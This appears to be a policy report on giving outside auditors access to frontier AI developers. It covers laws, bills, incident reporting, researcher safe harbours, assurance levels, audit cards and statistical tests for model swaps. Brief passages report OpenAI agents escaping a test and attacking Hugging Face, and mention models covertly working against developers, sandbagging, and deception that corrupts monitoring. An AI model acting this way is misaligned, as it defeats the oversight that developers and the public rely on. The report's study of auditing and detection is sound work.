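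Two California bills focused on auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and that developers that obtained a certificate receive some protection in lawsuits. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. As introduced, neither bill would have required frontier developers to undergo an audit. A register could make auditors more trustworthy, but they would still need someone to give them access.

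New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring tools but does not address auditors' access. The company that made a tool does not have to show the auditor its model, training data or records. The auditor can still calculate selection rates, but cannot establish much about why they differ.

Few employers have published audits under that law. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports on 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide that it doesn't cover their tools. But this is a bad result for a law about transparency, because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

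### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American text on access is only a bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It contains two separate checks.

The first resembles the Illinois audit. It applies to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each year, an auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The bill grants the auditor "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems", and other information reasonably necessary for the work. Because it names personnel and systems, it removes most of the doubt about whether the auditor can interview staff and access models. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor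 to read documents on its premises.

The second check applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. The assessment covers the company's internal use of its models as well as public releases. The verifier reports at least every six months.

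Several details of this second check address problems that evaluators have met in practice. The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes to a finished report before the government sees it. The report must describe any material limit on access. The verifier can also lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the failure and recommended a suitable remedy that the developer did not carry out. A lenient verifier risks its business, so it has reason to refuse a client that withholds evidence.

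Adequacy is still hard to judge. The bill defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people, the expected loss is 100 lives. The verifier must weigh this against benefits such as faster medical research. Nobody has reliable numbers for those benefits, so two competent verifiers with identical access could easily disagree.

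The clauses on redaction also need clearer drafting. One has the developer send the government a redacted copy of the annual audit report, while another requires an unredacted copy of any publication the developer has redacted. The difference matters a great deal if the redactions cover the main evidence, as they did in METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, notes that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace. The critique also warns that the bill has no clause tying this ban to the federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the ban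 could survive, and Illinois would lose its audit requirement with nothing to replace it.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the revised version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not signed on. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, so a stronger version may have a better chance. However, the three speakers at a panel on 1 December doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

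### Reports of incidents

Laws on incident reports guarantee a different kind of information, which can help auditors decide what records to request. An auditor may learn only from a report that an agent escaped its test environment in July, and can then ask for that month's logs.

Under SB 315, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). New York and the FRONTIER Act also set a 72-hour deadline. California allows 15 days in ordinary cases. Deadlines in the EU's code range from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

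The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A rival federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not have covered it either, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that, under the bill, a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties, but the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

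The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the incident. The bill lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, makes no exception for tests, and requires developers to state whether an incident involved internal use. But it does not define loss of control, so a developer could argue that the incident did not qualify. Reporting to a government office also gives outside investigators no access to the transcripts, which METR and Redwood Research saw only because OpenAI agreed to show them.

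### The White House accord and the government institutes

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord could bring in outside auditors well before 2028. But because it is voluntary, an auditor who is refused a document cannot go to court to get it, and the government cannot fine the company.

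Government testing institutes also depend on consent. In August 2024, what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute has similar arrangements with developers and no statutory power to demand a model. These voluntary agreements have produced some of the deepest outside testing so far, but a developer can refuse, as Anthropic reportedly did over Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute then had no right to insist and no regulator to appeal to.

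A voluntary agreement can provide deeper access than a law, because a developer may show a trusted institute things it would fight in court to keep from a regulator. The Commission's power could make developers more willing to cooperate early within Europe, since a developer that knows it may have to open its systems anyway has less to lose by doing so.

### Researchers and journalists whom nobody invited

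Most people who study AI systems have neither a contract with a developer nor government backing. They use ordinary accounts. The terms of service commonly forbid reverse engineering, some kinds of automated querying and attempts to get past safeguards, all of which an audit may require.

In January 2024, the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce near copies of film frames. Midjourney banned Southen's account, and then others he opened to continue the work. The next month, OpenAI told a court that The New York Times, which was suing it over copyright, had paid someone to hack its products. The newspaper replied that it had only prompted ChatGPT to look for copies of its articles. A doctoral student who can't afford a legal dispute like this one might well choose another topic.

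*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two safe harbours as a remedy. Under the legal one, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Developers could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies, and would explain any suspension and offer an independent appeal.

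The technical part of the safe harbour is more original than the legal part. Software companies have long promised not to sue people who report security holes, but an AI researcher can lose months of work to an automated ban even if no one threatens to sue. Criminals also try to get past safeguards and could call themselves researchers, but vetting by a third party largely addresses this risk, and a safe harbour need not turn off a filter or excuse real harm. However, vetting tends to favour people at well-known institutions, and journalists may not want to tell a company what they are investigating before they publish.

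After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope of the protection unclear. The broadest promise now is in the EU's code of practice, whose signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing models or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use findings as threats. The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

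OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all accepted these terms, but the terms protect evaluators whom the developer has admitted under its own published criteria. Someone who was rejected or never applied has no clear protection. The promise is also part of a plan to comply with European law, so researchers elsewhere should be careful about relying on it.

A protected researcher also needs somewhere to send the results. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a centre that passes reports to every developer affected. The centre is a good idea because the same attack often works on several companies' models, so telling only one company leaves the others exposed.

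American law offers uninvited researchers little certainty. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the policy does not bind private companies, and it is unclear whether research on bias counts as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the rules against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought many of their difficulties came from the companies' terms and bans.

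Article 40 of the EU's DSA gives some researchers a legal right to seek access to data. A researcher at a research organisation can apply to a national regulator for non-public data from a very large platform or search engine, in order to study systemic risks in the EU. The applicant must be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding and be able to protect the data. Now that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine, OpenAI should come under this rule. The right covers only data, so it does not guarantee access to a helpful-only model or a higher rate limit.

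### Should the law require access?

The main argument for a legal right to access is that developers can otherwise refuse it. Under a voluntary scheme, a company can give auditors generous access to a model it expects to do well and deny them access to the next one. A legal right would also make auditors less dependent on developers' goodwill, which has influenced how METR handles redactions.

A common rule would also be fairer to developers. At present, a company that opens its records to auditors exposes its mistakes to public criticism, while a rival that refuses access avoids it. Requiring access from every company would remove that advantage, but the audits would not be equally rigorous if each company could still choose a lenient auditor. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent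 such conflicts of interest.

Some forms of access raise serious security concerns. A law that gave ten audit firms copies of model weights would create ten more places to steal them from, and METR's security incidents show that auditors are targets. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to hand over copies, and the federal bill allows on-site reading. The Commission, however, can demand the weights, so its security will need to be as good as that of the companies it supervises.

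Cost is a weaker objection. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold would be spending about $333 million a year on AI development, so even a $10 million audit would add 3 per cent, or 0.3 per cent for a developer at the higher threshold. A shortage of qualified auditors is likely to matter more than the fee. If every covered developer needs a technically expert auditor in January 2028, some of those auditors will have little experience of the work.

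The best-supported objection to mandatory audits is that they turn into box-ticking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises it against OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, arguing that third-party audits and other central requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, similarly said at the December panel that legislators first need to define what an audit would measure and against which standards. His members have an interest in delay, but he is right about the lack of standards. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but hardly any exist for frontier AI safety.

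That is a good reason to expect modest conclusions from the first audits, but not to postpone access. A law can give auditors the right to interview staff, query internal models and draw their own samples of logs before anyone agrees on how to score a safety framework. However, DSA auditors had a legal right to relevant data from the start, and several still did little testing because the law did not specify how much was enough and their clients had no reason to ask for more. Penalties alone do not correct this. The maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, or about 13 minutes of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion.

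## How should an audit report state how far it can be trusted?

From 2028, large AI developers will have to publish a summary of each audit that Illinois law requires. Suppose a summary says that the auditor found no hidden flaw in a model. Readers have much less reason to believe that the model has none if the auditor spent two weeks querying it than if the auditor spent a year inside the company.

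If 10 per cent of similar models have a particular flaw, and two weeks of queries would reveal it 20 per cent of the time, then a model with a clean result still has about an 8 per cent chance of having the flaw. If a year of inside access would reveal it 90 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. In practice, auditors rarely know their detection rates, so they have to describe what they saw, for how long, and what they could have missed.

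### Four levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | weeks to a few months | months at least | several years | continuous |
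| Access | queries to several versions, chain of thought, filters on or off, a few internal documents | some model internals, samples of logs and training data, computing records, safety cases, interviews across the company | white-box access to all models, all training data, authority to examine anything | tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice |
| Methods | private tests, limited red teaming, document review | repeating some of the developer's tests, looking for sandbagging, checking that the public gets the tested model | constant automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers |
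| Can detect | dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | negligence, cherry-picked results | most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | any intentional concealment | problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | entirely new ways to cheat |
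| Ready | now | early to mid-2026 | possibly early 2027 | possibly late 2027 |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | several million dollars a year | several million dollars a year |

The dates are estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost figures are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

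An assurance level describes the confidence in a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The similarly named access levels, AL1 to AL3, describe only the access a developer provides.

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. If the company says that its model failed a biological weapons test, the auditors might read the results and run a few tests of their own. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the company's tests and check whether it followed its own rules when it approved the release. They would still assume that the company was not actively deceiving them, a possibility that only the top two levels address.

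Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, and count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first examples. In that review, METR tried to show where private evidence had informed its conclusions. Most outside evaluations at the time had only an ordinary user's access, so they would not have reached even AAL-1.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible for now. One reason is that auditors would need to know that nothing important was missing from the evidence. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips can account for 99 per cent of the hours the chips run in a year. The remaining 1 per cent equals 1,000 chips running all year, which is more than enough to strip the safeguards from a model. An employee could also carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

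The evidence auditors most need is also often mixed up with secrets that the company has good reason to protect. Auditors would have to keep watching, too, because someone can switch off a safety feature moments after they check it. Brundage and colleagues list evaluators who work inside the company as a low-tech way to monitor continuously, alongside technical options such as devices that send a small, agreed stream of data out of a data centre and let nothing back in.

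### Do the 2026 arrangements reach AAL-2?

The comparison here is this report's interpretation of criteria from Brundage and colleagues, who published their levels before Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluation and so did not rate it themselves.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest, because it gives evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. Infobae reports that Anthropic thinks evaluators need not only access to a model but also knowledge of how the company trained it and how its safeguards work. The evaluators cannot examine the model's architecture. This should not prevent an AAL-2 audit, which requires only partial access to internals, but it would be a problem at AAL-3, where auditors can examine anything.

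METR seems to have AAL-2 access but has not yet published an AAL-2 audit. It released its review of automated research at Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after the company announced the arrangement. The review covers one section of a risk report, whereas an AAL-2 audit takes months and covers the company's practices more broadly.

At OpenAI, Apollo Research has four months and access to training data, which fits AAL-2. But it can speak freely only with approved staff, and its four claims all concern models that might covertly work against their developers. If the work goes well, it could support AAL-2 conclusions about those claims, but not about OpenAI as a whole.

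Faculty, Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, may also get deep access. Rzeczpospolita's *Firma, która kontroluje Anthopic, jest od niego podwójnie zależna* reports that Faculty's specialists are to observe models during training, check safeguards before release and talk to staff. But AAL-2 also requires more independence than AAL-1, and Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and other business. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, sells AI services together with Anthropic.

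An evaluator can meet the AAL-2 standard on access but miss it on duration, breadth or independence. A single number would hide this, so a report should describe access, duration, breadth and independence separately.

### What an audit card records

*Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper, offers a form for stating how far an audit report can be trusted. The researchers drew on 25 earlier papers to choose six kinds of information that every evaluation report should contain. They then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for comprehensive information of each kind.

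| Field | What the report should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | the auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | scope, purpose, plans to repeat the test, and what would make the result obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | the method, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | access to the system, safeguards on or off, time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
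| Integrity | how the company chose and paid the auditors, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review | independent checks, a contact for corrections, a plain summary and definitions | 1.10 |

A card should also justify the auditors' choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Eighteen of the 20 reports acknowledged some limitations, but only 12 stated any assumptions.

Seven reports gave some information about access and resources, but none did so comprehensively. Only three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details were mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison for the model, not the evaluators. No report explicitly stated what would make its findings obsolete.

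The sample includes many developers' reports on their own models, for which outside access is less relevant. But outsiders did not do much better, as three of the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes described the access and resources behind them. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests, so a report that said nobody had reviewed it and explained why would get full marks for review.

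Some later reports are more informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out. Readers can therefore tell that METR agreed with the overall risk rating without endorsing the decision to leave evidence unpublished.

A useful entry for access can be short: "Four people, 15 working days, helpful-only model, chain of thought visible, no fine-tuning, no interviews." Someone who knows the field would see that these auditors could not use fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities. A full card takes more work to write, which *Audit Cards* acknowledges could burden small organisations.

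### When findings expire

An audit report should also state what would make each finding out of date, because developers keep changing their models, filters and prompts. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each finding comes with a list of the facts it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. The auditor also specifies which changes are large enough to require a review. If one of those changes occurs, the auditor flags or downgrades the finding until someone has reviewed it.

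Suppose an auditor concludes that a chatbot rarely helps with fraud. The auditor might state in the report that this finding applies to one set of weights, with the filter at a stated setting and without web browsing. If the developer loosens the filter or adds web browsing, the finding no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

Different parts of a company need checks at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would also trigger reviews, and software would continuously check for changes in the behaviour and settings of the service the public uses. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times since October 2025, but each review was a separate assessment. The November review concerned models from mid-July, so its conclusion was almost four months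 out of date when it was published.

There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new check. If a developer makes two changes a week and each needs a three-day review, the auditor would spend 312 days a year on reviews. An automated test could handle most small changes, but it should compare each new version with the one the auditor examined, not just with the previous version. Otherwise, ten updates that each raise a model's hacking score by 2 percentage points could add up to 20 points without crossing a 5-point threshold.

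### Testing whether two services run the same model

Validity conditions are useful only if someone can tell when they no longer hold. A cryptographic commitment can show that the weights are unchanged, but only if the developer cooperates. Statistical tests can also compare a model's answers with those of a trusted reference.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the reference and from the service, with the same sampling settings, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. One version of the test measures similarity as the share of positions at which two answers have the same character or token. With *S* for the average similarity between answers to the same prompt, the comparison is:

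difference = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(service, service) − 2 × *S*(reference, service)

If all three averages are 0.4, the difference is zero. If answers from the two sources match at only 30 per cent of positions, the difference is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. To check whether this could be chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels "reference" and "service" many times and see how often a difference at least that large appears.

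*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only answers from the service and a copy of the genuine model that the auditor can run. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the auditor takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the copy, and uses the copy's token probabilities to find where the service's answer ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so over 1,000 prompts about 100 answers should fall into the lowest tenth. If 180 do, the service is almost certainly running something different.

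The test's designers also considered a dishonest provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. They wanted the test prompts to look like ordinary traffic, because a provider that recognised them could answer them with the genuine model and keep using the cheaper one for other users.

A sensitive test might also mistake an honest provider's model for a swapped one, because running the same model on different hardware and software can change its answers slightly. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts a temperature setting to absorb shifts that affect all the answers. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely and compares the count with those from a range of legitimate set-ups.

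On real providers of two model families, *API-TAIL* met its criterion for false alarms on all 26 honest services tested in their plain form. It needed a few hundred requests to detect a provider that swapped 10 per cent of its answers. Those requests cost a few cents, and the test took a few minutes on a graphics processor, so it could be repeated every day. But 26 services is a small sample. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 11 per cent of honest services could still fail the criterion, even if these 26 were representative.

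These methods are easiest to use on open-weight models, because anyone can run the reference model. For a closed model, an auditor could save answers during the audit and later compare them with answers from the public service. A new filter or system prompt might also cause a mismatch, and the auditor would then know that something had changed but not what. A service can also pass with altered weights if the change affects only prompts the auditor did not try, as a backdoor would. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish the limits of such tests and have done little work on whether the tests can reliably detect changes to filters and prompts.

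### Could labels make weak audits look strong?

An assurance level or a completed card may give a weak audit more authority than it deserves. METR has had to correct a similar impression of its own work, even though no formal label was involved. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It describes the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements that gave METR no right to tell outsiders what it had found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would affect the developers' release decisions.

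AAL-1 could make such misunderstandings more common. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, but they still call it one. They also warn of the "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud and auditors promise much less. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* said that policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level, so policymakers may be especially easy to mislead.

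Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, has seen a similar problem in security audits of large organisations. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

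One argument for the levels is that readers will form an impression of an audit's strength anyway, and a defined label is better than a guess. By definition, an AAL-1 audit cannot detect intentional concealment, but the label conveys this only to people who know the definition. The report should therefore state the limitation next to the conclusion, for example as "limited assurance, three weeks, no check for concealment".

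Labels may also encourage companies to do the minimum needed to earn them. Until someone inspects AI auditors, an assurance level is mostly an auditor's claim about its own work. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that can inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, which would show whether the original auditor had earned the stated level. *Audit Cards* accepts that a card may contain false information and notes that other fields deal with this through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action.

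Auditors also need to be able to refuse to give a label. If every engagement received at least AAL-1, a developer could offer almost no access and still advertise that it had been audited. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason, as established auditing standards provide. Auditors can also decline to reach a conclusion, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6.
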